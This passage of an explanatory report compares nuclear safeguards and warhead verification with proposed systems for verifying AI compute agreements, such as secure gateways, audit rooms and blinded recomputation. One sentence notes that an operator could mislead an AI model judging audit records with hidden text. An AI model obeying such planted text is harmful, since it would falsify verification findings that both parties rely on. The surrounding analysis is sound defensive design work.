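A state that owns its chip factories and data centres can make all their records agree. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because a government can own a reactor, employ the people who run it and control the office that reports on its fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. It carries out these checks, called safeguards, mostly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, in which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

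### When the state is the suspect

Plant operators measure their uranium and plutonium and keep records. A national authority collects the records and reports to the agency, which sends inspectors to check. In the terms used for compute rules, the national authority is an auditor and the agency is a verifier with its own staff.

An IAEA article describes the national authority's work as the foundation for international safeguards, but the agency's inspectors still take their own measurements. According to a document published by the Acronym Institute, this is because domestic safeguards in the United States are mainly meant to stop thieves and other non-state groups, whereas IAEA safeguards are meant to detect diversion by the state itself. A national regulator may be excellent at catching thieves and still be unreliable at reporting diversion by the government that employs it.

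The agency does give some credit for independence. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) includes the effectiveness of the national system, and how independent the plant operator is of that system, among the factors used to estimate how many inspection days a plant needs. An independent regulator can therefore reduce the agency's workload without replacing its measurements.

Analysts also leave the state's intentions aside. They work out how it could technically obtain weapon material, without judging whether it wants to. The agency's inspection criteria from the 1980s and 1990s assume that a state may already have everything it needs to turn diverted material into bomb parts. The time this would take helps to determine how often inspectors visit:

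| Material | Amount that might be enough for one weapon | Estimated time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure plutonium oxide | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

### Borrowed fuel

The concealment methods in the glossary include falsifying records, tampering with cameras and seals, obstructing inspectors, and borrowing material from another site. They also include using dummy fuel, the nuclear equivalent of the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment.

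Suppose a country has two storage sites that should each hold 40 fuel assemblies, and it has secretly removed ten from the first. Before inspectors visit the first site, the country trucks in ten assemblies from the second. It returns them before the inspectors reach the second site a week later. The inspectors count 40 at each site, although only 70 assemblies are left in total.

The IAEA uses the term "collusion between facilities" for sites that move fuel between them to deceive inspectors. To catch it, inspectors visit both sites at once, or so soon after each other that nobody has time to move the fuel. At fuel fabrication plants, the agency can use short-notice random inspections instead. The operator declares its operating data in near real time, before it knows whether an inspector is coming. Inspectors then arrive on a random date and compare the plant with those declarations.

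Random visits work well against borrowing because the store is short whenever the borrowed fuel is elsewhere. If inspectors have a 2 per cent chance of visiting on any given day, or about seven visits a year, a store that is short all year has a less than 0.1 per cent chance (0.98³⁶⁵) of escaping detection.

An operator could borrow racks of chips in the same way. If every chip signs with its own key, inspectors can compare the lists of chips from two data centres and find any that appear on both. A colluding vendor could defeat this check by giving each chip a second identity. Inspecting both data centres simultaneously would still work, because the same chip can't be in both at once.

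Even nuclear inspectors face limits on surprise visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, though it may make some routine visits unannounced. The state must also agree to each inspector before they can work there, so a state with something to hide could reject inspectors who know its plants well.

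### Iraq and the undeclared sites

None of these methods finds material at a site that inspectors never enter. Iraq had joined the treaty, and before 1991 the agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Much of it was at sites that Iraq had never declared, and some was in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

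The earlier inspections in Iraq mainly checked whether declared material was still in place, and they found little wrong with the declared fuel. A compute inspector who counts only the racks on an operator's list could make the same mistake and miss a secret hall, even one next door.

In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's measurements in North Korea suggested that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The following year, the agency asked to see two undeclared sites. Although it had good evidence of concealment and a legal right to request such special inspections, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

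These discoveries led the agency to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but they can give as little as two hours for another building at a site they are already visiting. States have to accept the protocol separately, so the strongest powers apply only where a government has agreed to them.

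Inspectors also began to rely on traces a plant leaves behind. They wipe walls and equipment with very clean cloth, and a laboratory examines individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The particles can reveal past activities as well as current ones. Before entering, the team can take samples from its own hands and clothes, so that an honest state is not accused because of dust the inspectors brought with them.

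### Neighbours who inspect each other

During the 1980s, Brazil and Argentina both built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards, and each worried about the other. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. A second agreement that year brought in the IAEA.

The arrangement uses the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil. An Argentine inspector doesn't depend on the Brazilian government for a salary or a career, and Argentina has its own reasons to want to know the truth about Brazil's uranium. This is similar to refereed learning, where a verifier can benefit from two self-interested parties if their goals conflict.

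But neighbours with similar secrets could also agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA's separate inspections guard against that. When the agency shares equipment with a regional authority or a plant operator, it requires procedures that keep its own conclusions independent.

Brazil and Argentina had spent years improving relations before 1991, including through presidential visits to each other's nuclear sites. The United States and China could copy their exchange of inspectors more easily than the political relationship behind it. Brazil and Argentina's success is better evidence that mutual inspection can maintain an agreement between rivals whose relations are improving than that it can create one between hostile states.

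### Two demands on one instrument

An inspector also needs instruments, which are hardest to agree on for nuclear warheads. Before a warhead counts as dismantled under a treaty, the inspector wants to know that it is real. The warhead's owner, called the host, wants to keep its design secret. A radiation detector could show whether the warhead is real, but its raw readings would reveal a lot about the design.

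The inspector needs authentication, which is proof that the instrument gives true readings and has no hidden switch that the host can use. The host needs certification, which is proof that the instrument can't leak secrets. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that the host could pass off a fake warhead if authentication fails, and that a real warhead's design could leak if certification fails.

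The demands conflict because each side wants control of the same device. The host may suspect that a device supplied by the inspector contains a hidden transmitter, while the inspector may suspect that one supplied by the host has a hidden trigger that makes it show a green light. The inspector would also like to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then its memory may contain the secrets it was meant to protect.

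In practice, treaties have relied on simple measurements. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes one under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which had the same first stage, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions. The later New START treaty allowed only basic neutron counts, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors tested the counters with a known radiation source, but that can't rule out a hidden switch that falsifies the counts and stays off during the test.

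### A warhead behind an information barrier

An information barrier is meant to satisfy both sides. It is a layer of electronics or software that keeps the raw readings hidden and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail". A common version compares each warhead with a reference, called a template:

1. The two sides choose a reference warhead, for example by picking one at random from deployed missiles while the inspector watches.
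2. The device records the reference warhead's gamma radiation and stores the readings behind the barrier.
3. The host presents another warhead, usually in a closed container, and the device measures it the same way.
4. The device compares the two sets of readings.
5. A green light shows that they match within an agreed margin, and a red light shows that they don't.

Comparing a warhead with a reference warhead, or template, is worthless if the template is a fake, since every matching fake will then pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that the value of every measurement depends on an authentic template. Taking the template from a deployed missile helps because a state is unlikely to fill its missiles with fakes just to fool a future inspector. The two sides must then watch the warhead all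 the way to the measuring room.

Most earlier devices were also too complicated to inspect fully. A US system for a joint project with Russia and the IAEA used five computers, and its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Researchers from the UK and Norway later built a much simpler device with published software and circuit plans, but it still used a modern microcontroller.

### A processor too old to betray anyone

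*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built from an Apple IIe home computer. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust the processor. It is so weak that it has little room for a hidden program, since the measurement software takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs under 1,500 more to run. Its age also makes sabotage implausible. A chip designer in the 1970s would have had to plan a backdoor for an inspection device nobody had yet imagined, and the backdoor would have had to go unnoticed ever since.

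The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. If Tᵢ is the number in group i for the template and Mᵢ the number for the new object, it calculates:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A larger result means a poorer match. If a group has 10,000 counts in the template, a measurement of 10,100 adds 1 to the total and a measurement of 10,500 adds 25. Kütt and Glaser set an arbitrary pass mark of 100, but in practice two governments would have to negotiate the mark. In the test, the device compared the template with 150 measurements of a correct object and 150 of a wrong one, and the results for the two objects were clearly separate.

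The test used small laboratory sources rather than warheads. The template was radioactive cobalt, and the wrong object was the same cobalt with a little caesium added. The test therefore shows that the old computer can do the calculations, but nobody has yet tested the device against a determined host with a well-made fake.

Age only helps if the chip really is old. A company still makes the 6502, so a state could produce a modern copy with extra circuits. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing chips with the known design under an X-ray microscope, or finding a way to confirm their age. The Apple also needs two purpose-built cards. One converts the detector's signals into numbers, and a rigged converter could feed the processor false readings even if the processor is sound. The published circuit plans help, but inspectors would still have to check the parts.

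### Joint custody and random choice

Even if the design is simple, the host could alter the device that will measure its warhead. The two sides can make this risky by preparing many identical devices and assigning them at random. With 20 devices, for example, the inspector could take ten home to look for hidden switches, the host could take nine apart to look for transmitters, and the last one would measure the warhead. If the host had altered one device, there would be a 1 in 2 chance that the inspector took it home and only a 1 in 20 chance that it measured the warhead.

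The choice has to be unpredictable to both sides, which they can arrange by combining secret numbers from each. A laboratory also has to be able to detect the altered part. Otherwise, the host can alter all 20 devices without being caught, whichever ones are drawn.

The inspector and the host must keep the device in joint custody from the random draw until the measurement, so that neither is ever alone with it. They might store it behind two locks, seal the container and examine the seals together. Buying a device from an ordinary shop doesn't make it neutral. If the host bought it last month and kept it in a cupboard, the inspector should treat it as the host's. Random choice and joint custody could protect a data centre's monitoring equipment just as well.

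### Letting physics keep the secret

Some researchers try to avoid trusting electronics with the secret. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes a method in which the host puts an encrypting filter of undisclosed composition in the path of a neutron beam. The detector records only the combined effect of the warhead and the filter. If the reference warhead lets through 40 per cent of the neutrons at some energy and the filter lets through half of those, the inspector sees 20 per cent. A fake that lets through 60 per cent gives 30 per cent with the same filter, so the inspector knows something is wrong without learning either original figure.

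The host could cheat by making the filter thick enough to block everything, so the two sides agree on a minimum count. They also have to agree on how to check the neutron source and detector before and after the measurement. The method protects most, but not necessarily all, of the useful information about the warhead.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) adds a barrier built from analogue components. In an experiment, it could tell highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium substitute. The design uses analogue parts because inspectors can't yet examine every detail of digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. The Bochum researchers did find their test changes at 40 nanometres, but a scan like theirs can miss altered doping.

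Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, in about thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector. No accepted method yet exists for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. An AI treaty that depended on a chip both sides trusted would require solving this problem for a processor with millions of times as many transistors as the 6502.

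### How far the comparison holds for chips

The long record of nuclear safeguards is limited evidence about the United States and China. Both are among the five nuclear-weapon states, which accept inspection only through voluntary agreements. Each state lists the plants it is willing to open, and the International Atomic Energy Agency chooses which of them to inspect. The strictest safeguards have been tested on countries that had promised not to have nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind the two leading powers.

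Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Plutonium passes through some plants as powder or liquid, so every measurement has an error. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, an error of 1 per cent is 8 kilograms, enough for a weapon. Chips can be counted exactly, and so few companies make them that factory records can show how many should exist.

AI chips are easy to hide in small numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban groups of more than 16 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in a cupboard. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would need about two years to reach the proposal's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a single training run, while 1,000 chips in a hidden room would need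 about 12 days.

Turning used reactor fuel into weapon parts takes months, but an operator can switch the same GPUs from permitted inference to forbidden training in minutes. A declared cluster of 10,000 GPUs could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. Inspectors with a 2 per cent chance of arriving on any given day would almost always catch a store that was short of fuel all year, but they would have roughly a 4 per cent chance of being there during the training run. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

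Nuclear inspectors can detect uranium particles on a plant's walls long after it has stopped work. But a GPU that trained a forbidden model looks like any other once the operator has cleared the memory and deleted the logs, so inspectors who arrive late have little to find. The verifier therefore has to secure the evidence while the computation is running, for instance by fitting optical splitters that copy network traffic.

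Old processors can do only a small part of that job. A 400-gigabit network link can carry 50 billion bytes a second, while the 6502 in the Apple runs at a million clock cycles a second, so it would be at least 50,000 times too slow. It could still compare two short hashes and switch on a green light, which might be useful for the last step of a check that faster machines have prepared.

The template method doesn't transfer directly either. Warheads of one type give nearly the same readings, but there is no standard permitted training run to compare others against, so the verifier has to create a reference for each job by rerunning a sample of it. A pass-or-fail result is still useful because it lets the operator keep its model and data private during the comparison.

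Inspection conflicts with secrecy in both nuclear arms control and AI. An article in War on the Rocks cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. It calls the comparison with AI "methodological, not strategic". Nuclear rivals have sometimes accepted that neither could win, but a state that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly may see no reason for restraint. Harack and colleagues write that states can't reliably learn from outside what a rival's computers are doing. Satellites can show a new data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a model.

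*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful, and argues that with preparation, checking AI chips could become about as difficult as the nuclear problems that states have already managed. The preparation would include developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets. States would also set up an incomplete inspection system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly when the political will appears. Iraq is a good argument for starting early, because six years passed between the discovery of its secret nuclear programme in 1991 and the approval of stronger inspection rules.

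## Checking a data centre without a chip that both sides trust

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya advises AI researchers to give very low priority to finding a chip that rival states both trust, a problem that nuclear inspection hasn't solved either. He proposes that each side bring its own devices and use them to check the other side's. These devices are "unilaterally trusted", meaning that only one side trusts them.

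Cankaya assumes that the operator may be working with its government and every company in its country. The verifier may be a rival government backed by its own companies, and may want to steal the operator's models. Each side trusts only processors made in its own country, and inspecting a foreign one doesn't change that.

### Simple parts that both sides can inspect

If two rivals run computers in the same building, they need wiring that neither can secretly control. Cankaya uses optical parts that can't compute anything, so nobody can hide a program in them. A passive splitter divides the light from one fibre between two others, so both sides receive the same data. The simplest kind is made of glass strands fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

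A data diode is a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light that travels backwards. The operator can add splitters on both sides of the isolator to check that no light is travelling backwards.

The third group of parts is enclosures, which stop signals from bypassing the splitters and diodes. If examining a splitter or diode under a microscope isn't enough, inspectors can take it to a laboratory and cut it open, so splitters and diodes must be easy to replace at short notice.

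These parts determine who sees which data, but reading the light in the fibre still requires an optical receiver, which contains a complicated signal processor. Each side therefore uses its own receiver, connected to its own computer.

### One reply passing through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues apply this principle to a device they call a secure gateway, which all traffic between the data centre's servers and the outside world must pass through. The gateway sits just inside the point where the operator adds and removes internet encryption, so it handles readable data. The verifier's equipment must therefore process customers' private messages without leaking any of them.

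When a chatbot answers a customer's question, the answer leaves the data centre in packets, which are small blocks of data that each have a header for addressing and a payload for the content.

The operator could hide messages in the header, because it chooses the values of some fields. For example, a sender who chooses between two port numbers, which direct data to the right program, passes on one bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. A component called an active warden replaces the values in these fields and keeps a table of the changes so that the data still reaches the right program.

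The new values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who can guess them may be able to hijack a connection. But whoever chooses them could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a secret list of bits before either reveals its list, so neither can control the result. They then combine the lists, writing 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1100 give 1010. The warden uses the resulting values in a fixed order, so both sides can watch the outgoing traffic through splitters and confirm that every field has the right value.

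The gaps between packets could also carry a message, so the warden holds packets and releases them on a fixed schedule. This adds roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds to the customer's wait.

A processor that the verifier trusts then hashes the payloads in groups and sends the hashes out on a separate fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy of this output. The operator compares it with hashes computed from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the verifier's device sent anything else.

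A malicious device could still hide data in the timing of its signal or in a property of the light that the operator isn't measuring. To prevent this, the operator's equipment converts each hash from light to an electrical signal and sends it on with a new laser. This would let the operator alter the hash, so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original.

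If the operator encrypts traffic inside the building too, the gateway hashes the encrypted version. The operator then has to keep the keys so the audit machines can read the traffic later.

### The challenge and the cost of keeping records

The verifier now has a growing collection of hashes but no readable data. Later, perhaps months later, it picks some hashes at random and asks the operator for the records they were computed from.

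Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, and one question produces an answer of 120 packets and the next an answer of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator has to produce both questions, and both answers exactly as they left the building. Machines in an audit room then hash the records again and replay the work.

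The number of packets per hash is a compromise. Hashing every packet separately means both sides must store a huge number of hashes, while hashing a month of traffic together means the operator must replay a month of work to answer one challenge. Very small groups also threaten privacy. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. If a packet held one token and nothing else unpredictable, the verifier could hash every possible packet in advance and look up which token was sent. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

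The storage estimate is for 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs that answer customers' questions all year. If every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging, the operator has to store 1,260 petabytes a year. Disks for one copy would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier's hashes would take up another 200 petabytes, which would cost about €3.6 million at the same price per petabyte. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, and hashing 100 packets together would reduce the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes.

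They expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the salaries.

Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. The gateway could surround a few hundred inference chips, because they exchange most of their data among themselves. A training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster internal links.

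### What could still leak out

The gateway can't stop an operator from running a secret job. It is meant to stop the operator from getting the results out, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden data could still pass through it:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Time to send a one-terabyte model | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the AI's answers | 40 million bits a second | Over two days | Make replays match exactly |
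| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond slot | Up to about 1,900 bits a second per link | Over 130 years | Fix the number for each connection |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | About 22 million years | Look for unusual failure rates |

The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry far more information than the number of packets, so the warden would also have to put them in a fixed order.

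The wording of answers is by far the largest channel. Rounding can make a replay differ slightly from the original, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Within that tolerance, the operator can choose words that encode a hidden message. The estimate is about 0.1 bits per token, assuming 200,000 GPUs at full capacity and an operator who controls every answer. Without replay, each token could carry about 17 bits, and the operator could send out the same model in about 20 minutes. Exact replay would largely close the channel.

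An operator might not need to take a secretly trained model out of the building. It could use the model to answer customers while claiming that the answers came from a permitted one. Those answers would fail a replay with the permitted model.

Small results are harder to stop. A thousand bits is about 125 characters, enough for a short instruction or a yes-or-no answer that a secret job took a month to compute. The gateway also does not limit hidden data coming in. Cankaya and colleagues therefore also want to check how much computing the chips did. The verifier should measure the chips' speed itself for these checks, because a colluding vendor could understate it.

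### Inside the audit room

The audit room is a small, isolated group of computers inside the operator's own building, so the operator's confidential records never have to leave, even in encrypted form. Cankaya thinks three racks might be enough. An audit in his working draft goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link, which the operator monitors through splitters.
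2. The operator supplies the matching records, a list of the jobs they belong to and the technical details needed to replay them.
3. Splitters deliver the same data to at least three sets of machines. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
4. Each set checks the records against the hashes, replays the work and looks for violations.
5. The machines compare their conclusions, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree.
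6. The result goes out through the same kind of link as the gateway's hashes, with a fresh laser and a copy for each side.

The result can be limited to a list of the hashes that passed or, if there is a problem, the hashes of the suspicious records.

An operator fails the audit if it can't produce a record or produces one with the wrong hash. If the record is genuine but the replay gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or something may have malfunctioned. If the machines' answers differ from one another, no result comes out and both sides have to investigate.

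The operator could abuse the agreement rule by having its own machines object to every unfavourable finding. The verifier would see only that no result had arrived, so it needs the right to treat repeated missing results as grounds for an inspection.

The verifier could abuse the rule too. Its machines have access to the operator's secrets and can leak one bit per audit by deliberately failing or not failing. This could reveal a 256-bit encryption key over 256 audits, about half of which would fail. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate. Even a few leaked bits can matter here, whereas the gateway only has to keep hidden traffic too slow to be useful.

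Some rules also require judgement, for example about whether an answer helped someone plan fraud. Cankaya suggests that an AI model in the audit room could read the records and give a verdict. An operator might try to mislead the model with text hidden in the records. But if the agreement requires the operator to keep the records, the verifier can challenge them again years later with better software, so a coalition would have to invent records that also pass future tests.

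### Recomputing without the claimed answer

Replaying AI work takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes pairing a fast, untrusted machine with a small, trusted one. Suppose the operator claims that a model gave a certain answer to a question. The small machine sends the fast one the model and the question, but not the claimed answer. The fast machine runs the model and returns an answer, which the small machine compares with the claimed one.

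A corrupt machine with access to the claimed answer could copy it and return a perfect match. Withholding the answer prevents this. The trusted machine only has to pass on data and compare results, so engineers can keep it simple enough to check thoroughly.

This blinded recomputation is weaker if the operator's chip vendor also made the fast machine's chips. The operator and vendor could agree on a secret rule that gives specific false answers to certain questions, and the vendor could build it into every chip. The operator's servers and the fast machine would then independently produce the same false answer.

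To guard against this, the verifier can replay some of the work on different hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest having the operator convert its code to run on the verifier's own chips. They also consider imitating the operator's chips in software, but one expert they interviewed estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real chips. That would be affordable only for very small samples.

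### Collusion, malicious devices and shared flaws

Each part of the system withstands some kinds of cheating better than others:

| Part | Operator and vendor collude | The verifier's device is malicious | Both sides' devices share a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Forged chip signatures don't help, but a hidden transmitter in a server could bypass the gateway | The operator sees every hash and replaces the light that carries it | Some traffic might pass without a correct hash |
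| Audit room | False job details have to survive a replay on the verifier's machines | Disagreement blocks the output, but each deliberate failure can leak a bit | All the machines might give the same wrong verdict |
| Blinded recomputation | A secret rule in the vendor's chips might reproduce false answers | The fast machine has no way to send data outside | The small machines might accept a false match |

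The design's biggest improvement over attestation is in the first column. The verifier's evidence comes from traffic that its own device hashed, so it no longer depends on the chips' signatures. The vendor would have to sabotage that device instead. Cankaya and colleagues would build the gateway from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory can't easily predict what circuit the chip will contain.

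The last column understates one danger for the verifier. If the operator finds a flaw in the verifier's machine and makes it approve a false record, the operator's own machine will approve it too, and only the third party's machine can reveal the problem. The operator also needs the third party, in case the verifier has compromised the operator's machine to leak secrets. A third party that belongs to either coalition, or uses the same parts and software as one of them, adds little protection.

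Choosing a suitable third party could be difficult, because most designers of advanced chips depend on the same few factories. The small trusted machines don't need advanced chips, so independent suppliers should be easier to find. But small machines can still be insecure. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

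An attacker can also build a copy of the whole system and practise on it in private, but a real attack would have to defeat every layer at once. Disabling the verifier's device would stop the flow of hashes, which the verifier would notice. The operator would have to make the device keep producing believable hashes, backed by records that could pass later audits.

### Cheating or malfunction

When a replay doesn't match the operator's record, the operator may have lied, a stray particle may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. Cankaya calls this ambiguity the attribution problem. It weakens deterrence because an operator that can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less to fear from an audit.

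Suppose the verifier checks 10,000 answers a day, and one check in 100,000 fails even when the operator is honest. An honest operator would then face a false alarm about every ten days, and an agreement that treated each one as a violation wouldn't last long.

Excusing every mismatch would also be dangerous. Cankaya's example of a large fleet has 200,000 GPUs and handles about 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier tolerated one mismatch in 100,000, an operator with perfectly reliable machines could falsify 170,000 answers a day. At about 2,000 tokens per answer and 17 bits per token, those answers could carry roughly 0.7 gigabytes of hidden data a day. Sending out a one-terabyte model this way would take nearly four years, but the results of many smaller jobs would fit easily.

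The verifier can rule out some explanations by repeating the replay. If the audit machine made a random error, the second attempt will probably succeed. A false record will fail every time, but so will an honest record of a faulty chip's wrong answer. The verifier could then ask for more records from the same server. A faulty chip may well have made other mistakes, and inspectors could remove and test it.

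A chip's vendor is the obvious expert on whether the chip is faulty, but a colluding vendor can certify a fault that never existed. The verifier therefore has to take the chip away and test it independently. If the operator reports that the suspect chip was destroyed before anyone could test it, the verifier should rarely give the operator the benefit of the doubt.

Cankaya's working draft calls for a trial period in which both sides learn what ordinary false alarms look like. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure and closer investigation, and ending in a finding of either error or cheating. The draft does not specify the steps. It cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

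### What guards and inspectors still have to do

The gateway is useless if data can leave the building through another cable. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the wiring of the taps, and everyone who enters, including which devices they handle. The verifier would also install sensors for suspicious radio and sound signals. To protect the operator, these sensors could send out only an alarm.

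Servers might also communicate through the power supply or through changes in heat. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious of these routes, and recommends jamming radio signals and filtering the power lines. He thinks keeping such channels below a few thousand bits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits a second, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building would take about 250 years, but sending a page of text would take less than a minute.

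The system also depends on correct installation, because a corrupt auditor who leaves one fibre unconnected to the gateway could defeat it without touching a chip. The operator has similar worries about the verifier's inspectors. Cankaya suggests it could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. The verifier could similarly protect itself by having two teams trace every cable separately. Cankaya's draft leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

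The hashes then have to reach the verifier through a country that the operator's government may control. If the gateway signs a running summary of everything it has sent, the verifier can tell when a hash is missing. The verifier might also keep a representative in or near the building.

Finally, the verifier has to know that the data centre exists. If a government helps an operator build a secret one, nobody will install a gateway there.

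### Vetted devices and sealed servers

Baker and colleagues describe an alternative in which both sides accept the same monitoring device. The two sides would agree on a simple, public design, perhaps develop it together, and use it in every country. Each side could watch the devices being made, scan them and take a random sample apart. The operator would also limit what the devices can transmit, and the verifier would look for signs of tampering in later inspections.

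If the two sides shared a device, they would not need the duplicate machines or most of the splitters. But a hidden change that both sides' inspections miss could ruin the evidence or leak secrets, and the side that made it would have no reason to reveal it. Cankaya's arrangement is safer in that respect because each side still has its own device. Its drawback is that the rival machines have to give identical results, or the two sides will constantly investigate false alarms.

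Baker and colleagues also propose a trusted cluster, which resembles a simpler audit room. The verifier supplies, secures and runs the computers, while the operator guards the room around them, limits how much information leaves and inspects all of it. This is easier to build than three sets of machines, but the operator has no machine inside to confirm that the verifier's conclusions are correct.

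A tamper-proof server would go further than any of these monitoring systems by blocking forbidden work. Its enclosure would resist attempts to open it. Because the restrictions would be built into the server, they could protect against hidden data centres, which the gateway can't do. Inspectors would still have to find the factories, and perhaps the older chips, to ensure that every server had these protections.

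If such a lock requires regular permission for the server to keep running, a hostile verifier could shut down the operator's data centre by withholding that permission. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring approval from several parties, or letting the verifier see each permission without being able to refuse it. They say that suitable enclosures still need to be designed and manufactured. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that a highly capable state can't tamper with, so he uses seals only as an extra layer behind guards and cameras.

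### What has been built

Most of the gateway's parts already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange company, uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy, timestamp and store network traffic. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden that cleans headers and timing at high speed. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require a warden built directly into an FPGA's circuits, and nobody has made one yet.

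The complete gateway is only a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at 39 million bits a second, about 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. They propose a demonstration with one AI server, one gateway and one checking server, and argue that it would represent a large system fairly well because scaling up mostly means adding more of the same hardware. That is probably true of the electronics, but it is less convincing for physical security, since guarding one server in a laboratory is weak evidence that every cable and power line in a large data centre can be guarded.

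The audit room hasn't been built either, though several research prototypes resemble parts of it. TrustGuard uses a small checking device that repeats a processor's arithmetic before letting any output through. The device takes only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough for engineers to try to prove mathematically that it works. But TrustGuard relies on that single device being trustworthy, while the audit room has several, each designed on the assumption that the others may be compromised. Another project, SAFER PATH, was meant to compare results from different kinds of processor, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. It therefore didn't test whether using different processors would protect against a shared flaw.

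Independent attackers also still need to try to break the whole system. They could start with the alarm that must reach both governments when two rival devices disagree. Cankaya hasn't yet found a way to send it that a hostile state couldn't block or fake.

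## Replay, proofs and power readings as evidence

A gateway and an audit room give the verifier records to test. An operator who makes a declaration about those records claims that it is accurate and complete. The declaration is accurate if the operator did the declared work as stated, for instance if a certain model gave a certain answer, and complete if the chips did nothing else.

Evidence that declared work is genuine may not show whether the chips also did undeclared work. Suppose a cluster spends 60 per cent of its time answering customers and the rest training a forbidden model, but the operator declares the training time as idle. Every declared answer is genuine, so the verifier could check all of them without finding an error.

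An operator can also hide work by overstating the work it declares. It might declare that its chips computed the same answer 1,000 times when they computed it once and copied the result. Each record would pass a check, and the chips could do other work in the time the remaining 999 computations would have taken.

If the operator, vendor and auditor collude, the verifier can rely only on evidence it can test with its own computer or instruments.

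### Why the same job gives different numbers

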